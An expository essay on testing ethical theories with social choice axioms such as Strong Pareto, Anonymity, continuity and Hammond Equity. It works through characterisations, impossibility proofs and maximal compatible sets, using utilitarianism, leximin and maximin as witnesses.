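# Testing ethical theories with axioms from social choice: which principles fit together and what each one costs

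## What the method is and the terms it needs

Axiomatic social choice is a field on the border of economics and philosophy that studies how to rank outcomes when the people affected fare differently in them. Its practitioners write moral principles as exact conditions and then prove which of them can hold together. The field grew out of the theory of voting, and much of it still concerns elections. The same tools work on ethical theories because utilitarianism and its rivals each imply a ranking of outcomes from better to worse, which one can check against the conditions. Principles that look harmless one at a time can contradict each other without anyone noticing. In his Nobel lecture, *The Possibility of Social Choice*, the economist Amartya Sen (1999) remarked that common sense and informal reasoning could hardly have anticipated the field's most famous contradiction.

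### Ethical theories as ranking rules

If numbers can measure how well people's lives go, an outcome can be described by its welfare profile, a list of each person's level of well-being. An outcome in which Ann has 5 and Bob has 2 has the profile (5, 2). A ranking rule orders outcomes from better to worse by their welfare profiles. Unless otherwise noted, the ordering is complete, meaning that for any two profiles, either one is better or they are equally good. It is also transitive, meaning that any profile that equals or beats y also equals or beats every profile that y itself equals or beats. In *Social welfare functionals and interpersonal comparability*, D'Aspremont and Gevers (2002) describe the person doing the ranking as an "ethical observer", an ordinary citizen who judges outcomes on behalf of everyone.

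Total utilitarianism ranks outcomes by the sum of well-being. Leximin, which Sen developed from John Rawls's idea that a just society favours its worst-off members, ranks them by the well-being of the worst-off person and moves up to the next worst-off only to break a tie. If two people's well-being is (1, 9) in one outcome and (4, 4) in another, total utilitarianism ranks the first higher because its sum is 10 rather than 8. Leximin ranks the second higher because its worst-off person has 4 rather than 1. *Endogenous Inequality Aversion* (2026) sets up its utilitarian and Rawlsian rankings in the same way for medical triage, where life-years or survival probabilities often serve as the measure of welfare.

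A welfare profile leaves out a great deal, including why people's welfare changed. D'Aspremont (1985), in *Axioms for Social Welfare Orderings*, retells an example of Sen's. A tax lowers a rich person's welfare from 10 to 8 and raises a poor person's from 4 to 7. In the second case, a cheerful, healthy motorcyclist falls into a ditch and drops from 10 to 8, while a miserable pedestrian enjoys the sight and rises from 4 to 7. Because the numbers are the same, a rule that ranks outcomes only by their welfare profiles must rank both changes as improvements or neither. Many people would approve of the tax but not the accident. D'Aspremont accepts that the example has force but defends the restriction to welfare profiles mainly on practical grounds.

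Another worry is that morality also includes rights, promises and duties, which no ranking of outcomes captures. *Population Paradoxes without Transitivity*, a handbook chapter, replies that even a theory with these elements includes an account of beneficence, or doing good, which the chapter treats as resting on an ordering of outcomes. An impossibility proof about orderings therefore applies to that part of the theory.

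### Strong Pareto, Anonymity and continuity

In this field, an axiom is a moral principle stated as an exact condition that a ranking rule either meets or fails. Strong Pareto is the condition that an outcome is better if someone is better off in it and nobody is worse off, so (5, 3) is better than (5, 2). Anonymity is the condition that swapping people's levels of well-being doesn't change how good an outcome is, so (5, 2) and (2, 5) are equally good.

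Together, the two axioms can rank more pairs than either can alone. Strong Pareto doesn't rank (7, 3) against (2, 6), since Ann does better in the first and Bob in the second. But Anonymity makes (2, 6) exactly as good as (6, 2), and Strong Pareto ranks (7, 3) above (6, 2), so by transitivity (7, 3) is better than (2, 6). The philosopher Patrick Suppes proposed this joint test in 1966. It still doesn't rank (1, 9) against (4, 4), so utilitarians and followers of leximin can both accept it.

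*The Axiomatic Approach to Population Ethics* (Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson 2001) describes continuity as the condition that trade-offs within a fixed population are gradual, with no sudden jumps from better to worse. More exactly, if every profile in a sequence is at least as good as x, and the sequence converges to a limit, then the limit is at least as good as x. The same holds for "at least as bad". Leximin violates continuity because it ranks (2.1, 3), (2.01, 3), (2.001, 3) and so on above (2, 9), since the worst-off person in each has slightly more than 2, but it ranks their limit, (2, 3), below (2, 9).

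The table sets four rules against the three axioms. Maximin here means comparing the worst-off people and ignoring everyone else.

| Ranking rule | Strong Pareto | Anonymity | Continuity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total utilitarianism | meets | meets | meets |
| Leximin | meets | meets | fails: (2.01, 3) is above (2, 9), but (2, 3) is below it |
| Maximin | fails: (2, 5) and (2, 7) tie | meets | meets |
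| Weighted sum, with Ann counting double | meets | fails: (5, 2) scores 12, (2, 5) scores 9 | meets |

A fail in this table is an objection to a theory only if there is a good case for the axiom. *What's in an axiom?* (Endriss and Schmidtlein, 2025) points out that an axiom is "obviously true" to a mathematical logician but "obviously desirable" to a social choice theorist. According to the paper, the case for an axiom has to come from outside the formal system, usually from philosophy, and nobody need accept any given axiom in all circumstances. Even Strong Pareto is contestable. Someone who cares about equality for its own sake may doubt that (5, 9) is better than (5, 5). Blackorby and colleagues use a version which adds that two outcomes are equally good if everyone is equally well off in both. Because the same person might be born earlier in one outcome than in the other, this version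 forbids giving less weight to well-being merely because it comes later, so economists who discount the welfare of future generations have to weaken it.

### Three kinds of result

A possibility result shows that at least one ranking rule meets every axiom in a set. The usual proof is an example of such a rule, called a witness. Total utilitarianism is a witness for Strong Pareto, Anonymity and continuity, because raising one person's number raises the sum, reordering the numbers doesn't change it, and small changes in the numbers change it only slightly.

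This witness depends on the population being finite. Suppose instead that infinitely many people have 1 and infinitely many have 0, and lower one person from 1 to 0. By Strong Pareto, the new profile is worse. But infinitely many people remain at each level, so some reshuffling of names turns the new profile into the old one, and by Anonymity the two are equally good. A weaker requirement avoids the contradiction by saying only that relabelling people in the same way in both outcomes should not change how the outcomes compare. However, this requirement and Strong Pareto together leave some pairs of outcomes unranked, which is the starting point of *Maximal Social Welfare Relations on Infinite Populations Satisfying Permutation Invariance* (2024).

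A characterisation is a proof that exactly one rule, or one family of rules, meets a given set of axioms. D'Aspremont gives one for total utilitarianism, which keeps Strong Pareto and Anonymity and adds an axiom of unit comparability. Under this axiom, the ranking stays the same if one adds a constant to all of Ann's numbers and another constant to all of Bob's, or multiplies everybody's numbers by the same positive factor. The axiom is meant for an observer who can compare Ann's gains with Bob's but not Ann's level with Bob's. For example, subtracting 1 from Ann's numbers and 4 from Bob's turns (1, 5) and (2, 4) into (0, 1) and (1, 0), which Anonymity makes equally good. So (1, 5) and (2, 4) are equally good as well.

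The same subtraction works for any two profiles with equal sums. When the sums differ, the profile with the larger sum is better. For example, (3, 5) is as good as (2, 6) because their sums are equal, and (2, 6) is better than (2, 4) by Strong Pareto, so (3, 5) is better than (2, 4). For two people, then, ranking profiles by their sums is the only rule that satisfies all three axioms. d'Aspremont extends the result to larger groups by considering two people at a time.

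A theorem of this kind also helps identify which condition people disagree about. Leximin ranks (2, 4) above (1, 5) but ties (1, 0) with (0, 1), so its defenders must reject unit comparability. They can do so on the grounds that levels of well-being matter, and not only gains. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* makes similar use of a 1952 theorem by Kenneth May, which shows that majority voting is the only rule for choosing between two options that meets four conditions. A jury system that acquits unless a large majority votes to convict violates the condition of treating both options alike, but a presumption of innocence may justify this.

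An impossibility result is a proof that no rule meets a given set of axioms. *Axiomatic Choice* (2025) counts such a result as interesting when some rule meets each axiom on its own but no rule meets them all. We get an impossibility result if we replace unit comparability with a stricter condition, the ordinal restriction. It requires the ranking to stay the same when we stretch or squeeze Ann's and Bob's scales separately, as long as each person's own ordering of outcomes is preserved. A rule may then use the fact that Ann is better off in one outcome than in another, but not how much better off she is or how she compares with Bob. By Anonymity, (0, 1) and (1, 0) are equally good. Doubling Bob's scale turns them into (0, 2) and (1, 0), which must therefore be equally good too. By transitivity, (0, 2) and (0, 1) are then equally good, which contradicts Strong Pareto.

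Many rules satisfy Strong Pareto and Anonymity. Only one also satisfies unit comparability, and none also satisfies the ordinal restriction. Sen calls the search for a characterisation an exercise in "brinkmanship" because the theorist adds axioms until only one rule is left, and adding another may rule that one out too.

### Arrow, Sen and Parfit

The ordinal restriction was once close to orthodoxy. According to Sen, economists in the 1930s came to accept the argument of Lionel Robbins and others that comparisons of utility between people had no scientific basis. That left them with each person's own ordering of outcomes and the Pareto comparison, which cannot be used to judge a change that makes one person better off and another worse off.

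In *Social Choice and Individual Values* (1951), Kenneth Arrow considered a whole class of rules at once and asked which of them met certain axioms. Earlier writers, such as the Marquis de Condorcet in the eighteenth century, had mostly examined particular voting methods. There are too many possible rules to check one by one. Even three people voting between two options, with ties allowed as a result, have 3^8, or 6,561, possible rules, by the counting formula in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Arrow proved that no rule for combining people's preference orderings over three or more options meets a short list of mild-looking conditions.

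In 1970 Sen widened the information that a rule may use. His rules use numerical measures of how well each person fares, and separate axioms specify which comparisons between people are meaningful. The Nobel Prize's *Press release* for his 1998 award credits him with showing how assumptions about these comparisons affect whether a consistent, non-dictatorial rule exists. Blackorby and colleagues trace the method's use in population ethics, the comparison of outcomes with different numbers of people, to the philosopher Derek Parfit. Between 1976 and 1984 Parfit argued that classical utilitarianism favours a vast population with lives barely worth living over a smaller one with excellent lives. Avoiding this "repugnant conclusion" became an axiom, and researchers began looking for principles that satisfied it without having worse defects.

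### Two senses of cost

When axioms conflict, we have to drop at least one. The cost of dropping an axiom is the objectionable verdicts that the remaining rules then give, and the cost of keeping it is the other axioms we have to give up.

Strong Pareto, Anonymity and the ordinal restriction conflict, and with only two people, Ann and Bob, we can work out fully what follows from dropping each one. Without Strong Pareto, the only possible rule ranks all outcomes as equally good, including (0, 0) and (100, 100). Anonymity and the ordinal restriction together make two profiles tie whenever Ann has more in one and Bob has more in the other. Any two profiles therefore tie with each other, because both tie with a third in which Ann has more than in either and Bob has less. Without Anonymity, as d'Aspremont proves, one person's well-being decides every comparison and the other's only breaks ties.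 If Ann's decides, (1, 0) is better than (0, 1000). Without the ordinal restriction, total utilitarianism, leximin and many other rules become available, but using them requires evidence about how Ann's well-being compares with Bob's.

An ethical theory therefore cannot keep the ordinal restriction, Strong Pareto and Anonymity together. Giving up either Strong Pareto or Anonymity would severely damage the theory, but most people can do without the ordinal restriction.

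Published proofs often include an exercise that resembles working out what we give up by accepting an axiom. *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (2026) drops each of its axioms in turn and names a rule that satisfies the rest: total indifference without Strong Pareto, and sums with unequal weights without Anonymity. The aim is to show that no axiom is redundant, which Thomson (2001) discusses as the independence of axioms in *On the axiomatic method and its recent applications to game theory*. One such rule is enough to show this, but working out what we give up requires looking at all the rules that satisfy the remaining axioms, because some may be more attractive than the one named. A sum that weights people almost equally, for example, is much easier to accept than a dictatorship.

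William Thomson, as reported in *The probability of satisfying axioms* (Bardier, 2025), describes the programme as an attempt to draw the most precise line possible between compatible and incompatible axioms. *Axiomatic Engineering* (Endriss, 2025) lists its basic moves as identifying requirements, formalising them and exploring their consequences. The following steps apply the method to a conflict between moral principles and carry it through to a decision.

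1. Collect the moral principles at stake, in ordinary words.
2. Write each one as an axiom.
3. Look for a witness that meets them all, or prove that there is none.
4. If there is none, find each minimal conflict: a set of axioms that no rule can meet together, though removing any one of them makes the rest consistent.
5. List the maximal compatible sets, meaning the consistent sets to which no other axiom on the list can be added without contradiction, and compare what each leaves out. This is maximal compatibility analysis.
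6. Work out what it costs to drop each axiom and what it costs to keep it.
7. Decide which axiom to give up, by moral argument.

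## Turning a moral principle into an axiom

Many people believe that a society should give priority to its worse-off members. This belief is too vague to check a ranking rule against. To write it as an axiom, we have to specify what the worse off have less of, how much others may lose for their sake, and whether helping them makes an outcome better or merely no worse.

### What the axiom ranks

In the early twentieth century, the economists Arthur Pigou and Hugh Dalton first stated the idea for income. They argued that moving money from a richer person to a poorer one is an improvement, as long as the recipient doesn't end up richer than the giver. Utilitarians can agree. d'Aspremont and Gevers describe a simple utilitarian doctrine in which well-being depends only on a person's own income, with diminishing returns, and society should maximise total well-being. If well-being is the square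 root of income, incomes of 2 and 10 give a total of about 4.58. Transferring 2 from the richer person to the poorer one makes the incomes 4 and 8 and raises the total to about 4.83.

If 2, 10, 4 and 8 are levels of well-being rather than incomes, both outcomes total 12, and total utilitarianism ranks them as equally good. So total utilitarianism implies the principle when it is applied to income but conflicts with it when it is applied to well-being.

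An axiom about well-being also has to specify a time span. In *Utilitarianism and the Theory of Justice*, Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson (1999) measure well-being over a whole lifetime and include health, autonomy, accomplishment and good relationships as well as enjoyment. On this measure, someone having a miserable year in an otherwise excellent life isn't among the worse off, so a priority axiom gives her no special claim. D'Aspremont and Gevers leave the choice of measure to the person doing the ranking, who may prefer life expectancy or the range of opportunities open to each person.

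### Which cases the axiom covers

Few axioms constrain a rule in every case. Endriss and Schmidtlein define an axiom's scope as the set of cases it covers, where a case is covered if some rule that satisfies the axiom differs only in that case from some rule that violates it. Their examples come from voting, where a case is a list of the voters' preference orderings and the rule picks a winner or a set of tied winners.

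Pareto Efficiency forbids choosing an option if there is another option that every voter prefers to it. If three voters rank the options a-b-c, b-c-a and b-a-c, all of them prefer b to c, so c may not win. If they rank them a-b-c, b-c-a and c-a-b, there is no option that all three prefer to another, so the axiom rules none of them out. With a fixed set of voters, Anonymity covers every case except those in which all the ballots are identical, because swapping identical ballots changes nothing.

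For a rule that ranks welfare profiles, a case is a comparison between two profiles. A priority axiom might cover only comparisons in which one person gains, one person loses and everyone else is unaffected. It would then not directly settle whether to help one very badly off person or a thousand people who are slightly less badly off. An axiom this narrow can still be useful because transitivity extends it to other comparisons, sometimes more than its author intended.

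### One case at a time or several together

We can detect a violation of some axioms by looking at a single case, but for others we have to compare two or more. Endriss and Schmidtlein define an axiom's dimensionality as the number of cases we may need to inspect together to find a violation. They use dimensionality and scope to make precise a classification that Peter Fishburn proposed in 1973.

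| Fishburn's class | Cases needed to expose a violation | Example from voting |
|---|---|---|
| Existential: there must be at least one case of a certain kind | Usually all of them | Nondictatorship: no voter's favourite is the sole winner in every case |
| Universal and interprofile: links several cases | Two, occasionally three | Anonymity: swapping ballots between voters doesn't change the winner |
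| Universal, intraprofile and active: applies to one case at a time, and only to some cases | One | Pareto Efficiency |
| Universal, intraprofile and passive: applies to one case at a time, and to every case | One | Resoluteness: there is always a single winner |

A small change of wording can move an axiom from one class to another. In 1970 Sen proposed an axiom of Liberalism, which gives each person control over the choice between two social states, such as two that differ only in whether her bedroom walls are white or pink. Society may not choose the one she likes less. If the axiom fixes in advance which pair each person controls, one case is enough to show a violation. But if it requires only that each person control some pair, we may have to check every case to tell whether a rule complies. Endriss and Schmidtlein find it unclear which reading Sen intended, though his impossibility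 theorem holds on both.

The class of an axiom affects how people can argue about it. Anyone who doubts an intraprofile axiom can look for a single case where it gives a bad verdict. An interprofile axiom such as Anonymity for voting gives no verdict on any one election, so its defenders have to argue about which differences between elections can justify different results. For Anonymity, they have to argue that it shouldn't matter who cast which ballot.

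### "Better" or "at least as good"

The Pigou-Dalton transfer axiom applies an old idea about income to well-being. If a better-off person loses some amount of well-being, a worse-off person gains the same amount without overtaking the other, and nobody else's level changes, the axiom requires the new outcome to be better. Going from (2, 10) to (4, 8) is such a transfer.

Total utilitarianism violates the axiom because it ranks (2, 10) and (4, 8) as equally good. It satisfies a weaker version that replaces "better" with "at least as good". Prioritarian rules, which give more weight to gains for people who are worse off, satisfy both versions. One such rule adds up the square roots of people's well-being, so (2, 10) scores about 4.58 and (4, 8) about 4.83.

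Even a rule that ranks all outcomes as equally good satisfies the "at least as good" version. Such axioms therefore need to be combined with one that requires some outcomes to be strictly better, usually Strong Pareto.

### A stronger axiom from the same slogan

Hammond Equity, named after the economist Peter Hammond, drops the requirement that the gain match the loss. If a better-off person loses, a worse-off person gains without overtaking the other, and nobody else's level changes, the new outcome must be at least as good. This covers the move from (2, 10) to (4, 8), but also the move from (2, 10) to (2.1, 3), in which one person gains 0.1, the other loses 7 and the total falls from 12 to 5.1. Pigou-Dalton doesn't apply to this second move, and under the square-root rule it makes the outcome worse, lowering the score from about 4.58 to 3.18.

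Hammond Equity is only slightly weaker with "at least as good" than with "better", because combining it with Strong Pareto still produces strict rankings. Hammond Equity makes (2.05, 3) at least as good as (2, 10), and Strong Pareto makes (2.1, 3) better than (2.05, 3), so (2.1, 3) is strictly better than (2, 10). Strong Pareto doesn't strengthen the "at least as good" version of Pigou-Dalton in the same way, since total utilitarianism satisfies both and still ranks (2, 10) and (4, 8) as equally good.

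One axiom is stronger than another if every rule that meets the first also meets the second, but not the other way round. Hammond Equity is stronger than the "at least as good" version of Pigou-Dalton. (Endriss and Schmidtlein also measure strength numerically, by the share of all possible rules that an axiom excludes.)

Authors generally look for the weakest axiom that still captures their principle, and Endriss and Schmidtlein give two reasons. A weaker axiom is less controversial, because anyone who accepts a stronger version must also accept the weaker one. A result that follows from weak axioms is also more surprising. Utilitarians and prioritarians can dismiss an impossibility proof that relies on Hammond Equity, because they never accepted that axiom, but they can't dismiss one that relies only on the "at least as good" version of Pigou-Dalton. For the same reason, Thomson advises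 anyone who meets an impossibility theorem to substitute weaker versions of the axioms and see whether the impossibility persists.

An axiom can be weakened so much that it no longer captures the principle behind it. Nondictatorship, for example, is a very weak form of Anonymity. A rule that follows one voter's wishes in every case but one still satisfies it, yet few people who object to dictatorship would accept that rule.

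### Separability

Under separability, people whom a choice doesn't affect shouldn't influence it. More exactly, if Cal has the same level in two profiles, moving him to a different level, the same in both, must not change how the profiles compare. The same goes for any group of unaffected people. Total utilitarianism and prioritarian sums meet this axiom because Cal adds the same amount to each profile's total. Leximin meets it too, but maximin doesn't. Maximin ranks (2, 3, 10) above (1, 5, 10), but if Cal, the third person, has 0 instead of 10 in both profiles, they tie.

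Separability is appealing partly for practical reasons. Blackorby and colleagues explain that a separable rule contains a consistent smaller rule for each group of people, including each generation. A government can then rank policies that affect only people now alive without finding out how well the dead lived.

Separability is also morally contentious, because it excludes some forms of concern for equality while allowing priority for the worse off. Many people use the two phrases interchangeably. One excluded rule adds up everyone's well-being and subtracts half the gap between the best-off and worst-off person. Its ranking of outcomes for Ann and Bob depends on how well off Cal is. When Cal has 4, it ranks (4, 4, 4) above (3, 6, 4), by 12 to 11.5. When Cal has 20, it ranks (3, 6, 20) above (4, 4, 20), by 20.5 to 20. Someone who cares about how equal the whole society is may find this reasonable,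 since equality between Ann and Bob does little for a society in which Cal is far better off than both.

### The welfarism theorem

The rules considered so far look only at how well off people are. A more general kind of rule can also use a full description of each outcome, including who kept which promises and who worked hard. Call a list of everyone's level of well-being in every outcome a welfare table. For each table, the general rule produces a ranking of the outcomes. Blackorby and colleagues show that, with at least three outcomes, the following conditions together prevent the rule from using the descriptions at all:

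- **Unrestricted domain:** the rule produces a ranking for every logically possible welfare table.
- **Independence of irrelevant alternatives:** if two tables give everyone the same levels in outcome x and the same levels in outcome y, the rule ranks x against y in the same way under both.
- **Pareto indifference:** if everyone is equally well off in two outcomes, the outcomes are equally good.

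Suppose someone has promised Ann a house. In Keep, Ann gets the house. In Break, Bob gets it. In Heads and Tails there was no promise, and a coin toss gives the house to Ann in Heads and to Bob in Tails. Each pair of numbers below gives Ann's level and then Bob's.

| Welfare table | Keep | Break | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (6, 3) | (4, 6) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| B | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (6, 3) | (4, 6) |
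| C | (6, 3) | (4, 6) | (6, 3) | (4, 6) |

Someone who believes in keeping promises might rank Keep above Break in table A, because the promise matters more than a slightly larger total. In table B, which involves no promise, she might rank Tails above Heads because its total is 10 rather than 9. Unrestricted domain requires her to rank the outcomes in table C as well. Independence implies that Keep is still better than Break there, and that Tails is still better than Heads. But Pareto indifference implies that Break is exactly as good as Tails, and that Heads is exactly as good as Keep. It follows that Keep is better than itself, which is impossible.

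The same argument applies to any two pairs of outcomes with matching welfare levels, though it needs extra steps if the pairs share an outcome. So only welfare levels can matter, a view philosophers call welfarism. A welfarist rule may give Ann double weight in every outcome, but not extra weight only in the outcomes where she has worked hard or someone has wronged her.

None of the three conditions mentions promises, rights or desert, and it is easy to accept them without noticing that they exclude these considerations. Unrestricted domain may not even be listed as an axiom. Endriss and Schmidtlein, for example, treat it as part of the definition of a voting rule. Someone who believes that promises matter would most naturally reject Pareto indifference. She can say that Break is worse than Tails, even though everyone is equally well off in both, because Break wrongs Ann and Tails wrongs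 nobody.

Welfarists can reply by widening what counts as welfare. Blackorby and colleagues include autonomy and liberty in well-being, and value them only for what they contribute to it. Hammond (1992), in *Consequentialist Decision Theory and Utilitarian Ethics*, goes further, claiming that a measure of individual welfare can include everything ethically relevant to individuals. If a broken promise lowers Ann's welfare, Break and Tails no longer have the same welfare profile when everything else is equal. But we then have to decide how bad a broken promise is before we can assign a number to Ann's welfare, so the moral argument becomes one about how to measure welfare instead of which ranking rule to use. Hammond accepts this, and regards what counts as a person's welfare as an ethical question.

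Blackorby and colleagues also discuss critics who would replace well-being with opportunities for well-being, on the grounds that people are responsible for their own choices. They reply that welfarists often favour providing opportunities too, but for the sake of the well-being that results, much as parents do for their children. This reply is unlikely to satisfy someone who thinks that squandering a good chance gives a person a weaker claim than never having had one. If two such people both have a well-being level of 2, a welfarist rule can't give one a weaker claim for having squandered a chance.

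### Common mistakes and how to check for them

A theorist who wants to defend leximin could propose the axiom that an outcome is better whenever its worst-off person is better off. This axiom already contains most of leximin, and nobody who doubts the theory would accept it. Endriss and Schmidtlein report that Thomson, in his guide to the axiomatic method, warns that a study should start from properties that matter, not from the wish to find a neat characterisation of a particular rule.

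Hammond Equity is a less obvious example. For two people, leximin is the only rule that meets Hammond Equity, Strong Pareto and Anonymity. Anonymity lets us write the lower level first in each profile, and the other two axioms then rank any two profiles as leximin does. If the first numbers are equal, Strong Pareto favours the profile with the higher second number. If they differ, call the profile with the higher first number A and the other B. When A's second number is at least as high as B's, A is better by Strong Pareto. When it is lower, A is better by the argument that put (2.1, 3) above (2, 10).

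We can check for this mistake by looking for a well-known rival theory that satisfies the new axiom together with the uncontroversial ones. The "at least as good" version of Pigou-Dalton passes this test, since total utilitarianism, prioritarian sums and leximin all satisfy it along with Strong Pareto and Anonymity. Hammond Equity fails the test when there are only two people. It may still be a sound principle, but anyone who defends it in that case, along with the other two axioms, has to defend leximin's verdicts too.

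Another mistake is to give an axiom a name that suggests more than its formula requires. *Non-bossiness* (Thomson 2014) discusses several interpretations of a condition on rules for dividing goods. A rule is "non-bossy" if, whenever a change in one person's preferences leaves her own share the same, everyone else's share also stays the same. If people pick objects one at a time and Ann always picks first, the rule is non-bossy, even though the others might consider Ann bossy. Similarly, on the looser reading of Sen's Liberalism, a rule could satisfy the axiom by giving Ann control over the colour of Bob's bedroom.

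Hammond has a similar complaint about Arrow's independence of irrelevant alternatives, which he would prefer to call "independence of irrelevant personal comparisons". Arrow's rules use only people's preference orderings, and his axiom stops them from using how people rank other options as a clue to how much each person has at stake in a choice between two. Someone who accepts the axiom because irrelevant options shouldn't matter may not realise that it also rules out this way of comparing people. We can check for this kind of problem by reading the formula without the name and listing some rules that satisfy it. If the name suggests that the axiom would exclude any of those rules, we need a different name or a different formula.

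An axiom can also be stronger than the intuition behind it. Someone might accept Hammond Equity with moves like (2, 10) to (4, 8) in mind, and only later notice that it also covers the move from (2, 10) to (2.1, 3). One way to catch this is to test the axiom with the most extreme numbers its formula allows, then apply it several times in a row.

The second test can expose problems that the first one misses. Suppose we weaken Hammond Equity so that it applies only if the worse-off person gains at least a tenth of what the better-off person loses. Ann starts at 2, Bob at 10 and Cal at 30. Cal loses 10 and Bob gains 1, giving (2, 11, 20). Then Bob loses 1 and Ann gains 0.1, giving (2.1, 10, 20). Each step is within the limit, so by transitivity the final profile is at least as good as the first. Overall, Cal has lost 10, Ann has gained 0.1 and Bob is back where he began. Cal's loss is a hundred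 times Ann's gain, although the axiom seemed to permit a loss of at most ten times the gain. If we also accept separability, the same ranking holds whatever Bob's level is.

In an interview published as *William Thomson* (Chun and Chambers, 2021), Thomson recommends asking whether the man on the street would understand the idea behind an axiom and endorse it, at least in some circumstances. He makes an exception for technical axioms, which he accepts as temporary crutches when a problem is otherwise intractable. These axioms need checking too, because some exclude serious moral theories. Continuity, for example, can look like a mathematical convenience, but it rules out leximin.

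## Proving a clash and listing the maximal compatible sets

Strong Pareto, Continuity, Hammond Equity and Minimal Aggregation are four axioms for ranking outcomes in a fixed group of at least two people. The first three are familiar, and the fourth is new. Under Hammond Equity, even a tiny gain to a worse-off person can justify a large loss to a better-off person who remains at least as well off as the first. Minimal Aggregation requires that in at least one case, an outcome becomes better when a worst-off person loses and everyone else gains.

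Minimal Aggregation is very weak, since a rule can satisfy it by letting the many outweigh the worst-off person in a single comparison. Even so, no rule satisfies all four axioms. To see which axioms clash, we have to find the minimal conflicts.

### Hammond Equity against Strong Pareto and Continuity

Ann has 100 and Bob has 0. Suppose Ann falls to 1 and Bob rises to d, a positive number no greater than 1. The better-off person has lost and the worse-off person has gained without overtaking her, so by Hammond Equity (1, d) is at least as good as (100, 0). This is true when d is 0.1, 0.01, 0.001 and so on, and these profiles converge to (1, 0), so by Continuity (1, 0) is at least as good as (100, 0). But Ann is better off in (100, 0) and Bob is no worse off, so by Strong Pareto (100, 0) is better than (1, 0), which is a contradiction.

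The same proof works in a larger group if everyone else's level stays fixed. It doesn't use transitivity or Anonymity, so a theory can't avoid the clash by favouring some people over others.

### Hammond Equity against Minimal Aggregation

Suppose someone claims that (1, 9, 9) is better than (2, 5, 5) because gains of 4 for two people outweigh a loss of 1 for the worst-off person. We can move from (1, 9, 9) to (2, 5, 5) in two steps. First, the worst-off person rises to 1.5 and the second person falls to 5, giving (1.5, 5, 9). Then the worst-off person rises to 2 and the third falls to 5, giving (2, 5, 5). By Hammond Equity, each profile is at least as good as the one before it. By transitivity, (2, 5, 5) is at least as good as (1, 9, 9), which contradicts the claim.

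The general proof has the same form. Let x be any profile, and let y be the result of lowering a worst-off person in x and raising everyone else. If there are n people, we can go from y back to x in n − 1 steps. Each step lowers one of the other people to the level they have in x and gives the worst-off person back 1/(n − 1) of their loss. The worst-off person never rises above their own level in x, which is the lowest in x, so they never overtake anyone. Hammond Equity therefore applies at every step, and x is at least as good as y. This holds however large the gains are and however many people receive them.

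The two conflicts are related, because a complete ranking that satisfies Strong Pareto and Continuity also satisfies Minimal Aggregation. For example, (2, 9, 9) is better than (2, 5, 5) by Strong Pareto. If (2, 5, 5) were at least as good as (1.9, 9, 9), (1.99, 9, 9), (1.999, 9, 9) and so on, then by Continuity it would be at least as good as (2, 9, 9), contradicting Strong Pareto. So the gains to the others must outweigh some small loss to the worst-off person.

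### From minimal conflicts to maximal compatible sets

A finite set of axioms is inconsistent exactly when it contains a minimal conflict. We can find one in any inconsistent set by removing axioms one at a time, keeping the rest inconsistent, until removing any other axiom would make the set consistent. To make the full list consistent, we must therefore remove at least one axiom from every minimal conflict. The remaining axioms form a maximal compatible set if putting back any one of the removed axioms would restore a conflict.

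In the example, removing Hammond Equity resolves both conflicts. If we keep it, we have to remove Minimal Aggregation and either Continuity or Strong Pareto.

| Axioms removed | Maximal compatible set | Witness |
|---|---|---|
| Hammond Equity | Strong Pareto, Continuity, Minimal Aggregation | Utilitarianism |
| Continuity, Minimal Aggregation | Strong Pareto, Hammond Equity | Leximin |
| Strong Pareto, Minimal Aggregation | Continuity, Hammond Equity | Maximin |

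Each removal is minimal, meaning that we can't put any of its axioms back without restoring the clash. *Generalizing Redundancy in Propositional Logic* (2012) uses the word "irreducible" for this property. Minimal removals can differ in size, and here one has a single axiom while the others have two. Computer scientists use the same idea to diagnose faulty systems by finding a set of components whose removal makes the rest work again.

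The relationship also holds in reverse, by a theorem that *Efficiently Explaining CSPs with Unsatisfiable Subset Optimization* (2021) traces to Raymond Reiter's 1987 work. If we take at least one axiom from every removal in the table, and none unnecessarily, we get a minimal conflict. Every such conflict includes Hammond Equity, since it is the only axiom in the first row. Adding Minimal Aggregation covers the other two rows, and so does adding Continuity and Strong Pareto together. These are the two conflicts we started with.

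With four axioms, we can also check all 16 possible sets, counting the empty one. The three witnesses show that 11 are consistent, and each of the other five contains at least one of the two conflicts. Longer lists of axioms have too many sets to check by hand, which is one reason researchers search by computer.

### Checking the witnesses

We already know that **utilitarianism** meets Strong Pareto and Continuity and fails Hammond Equity by ranking (2, 10) above (2.1, 3). It meets Minimal Aggregation, since going from (2, 5, 5) to (1, 9, 9) raises the sum of well-being from 12 to 19.

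**Leximin** lists the levels in each profile from lowest to highest and ranks the profiles by the first place where the lists differ, with the higher number being better. When someone gains and nobody loses, no place in the list goes down and at least one goes up, so leximin meets Strong Pareto. In a Hammond Equity change, the lowest level affected is the gainer's old one. One person leaves that level and nobody falls to it or below it, so the new profile has the higher number at the first difference, and leximin meets Hammond Equity. Besides Continuity, leximin fails Minimal Aggregation, because a loss to a worst-off person always lowers the first number on the list.

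**Maximin** satisfies Continuity because small changes in people's levels change the lowest level only slightly. It satisfies Hammond Equity because the gainer ends up above their old level and the only person who loses ends up at least as well off as the gainer, so the lowest level doesn't fall. It fails Strong Pareto and, for the same reason as leximin, Minimal Aggregation.

### What each choice costs

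The cost of each choice lies in the verdicts that all the remaining rules share, which may be milder than those of the witness.

Giving up Hammond Equity allows utilitarianism, which has some harsh results. In a town of 20,001 people, it counts lowering the worst-off person from 10 to 0 as an improvement if each of the others gains 0.001, because their gains add up to 20. However, the same three axioms also allow rules that favour the worse off much more strongly. One such rule gives a person with well-being w a score of −e^(−5w) and adds up the scores, so extra well-being quickly counts for less as a person's level rises. Utilitarianism ranks even (1, 1) below (100, 0), whereas this rule ranks (1, d) at least as high as (100, 0) once d reaches about 0.00135. Every complete rule in this set ranks (100, 0) above (1, d) for some positive d, but we can make the range of such d as small as we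 like by choosing a steeper rule. This is a small concession, and anyone who objects only to utilitarianism's treatment of the town can avoid it without returning to Hammond Equity.

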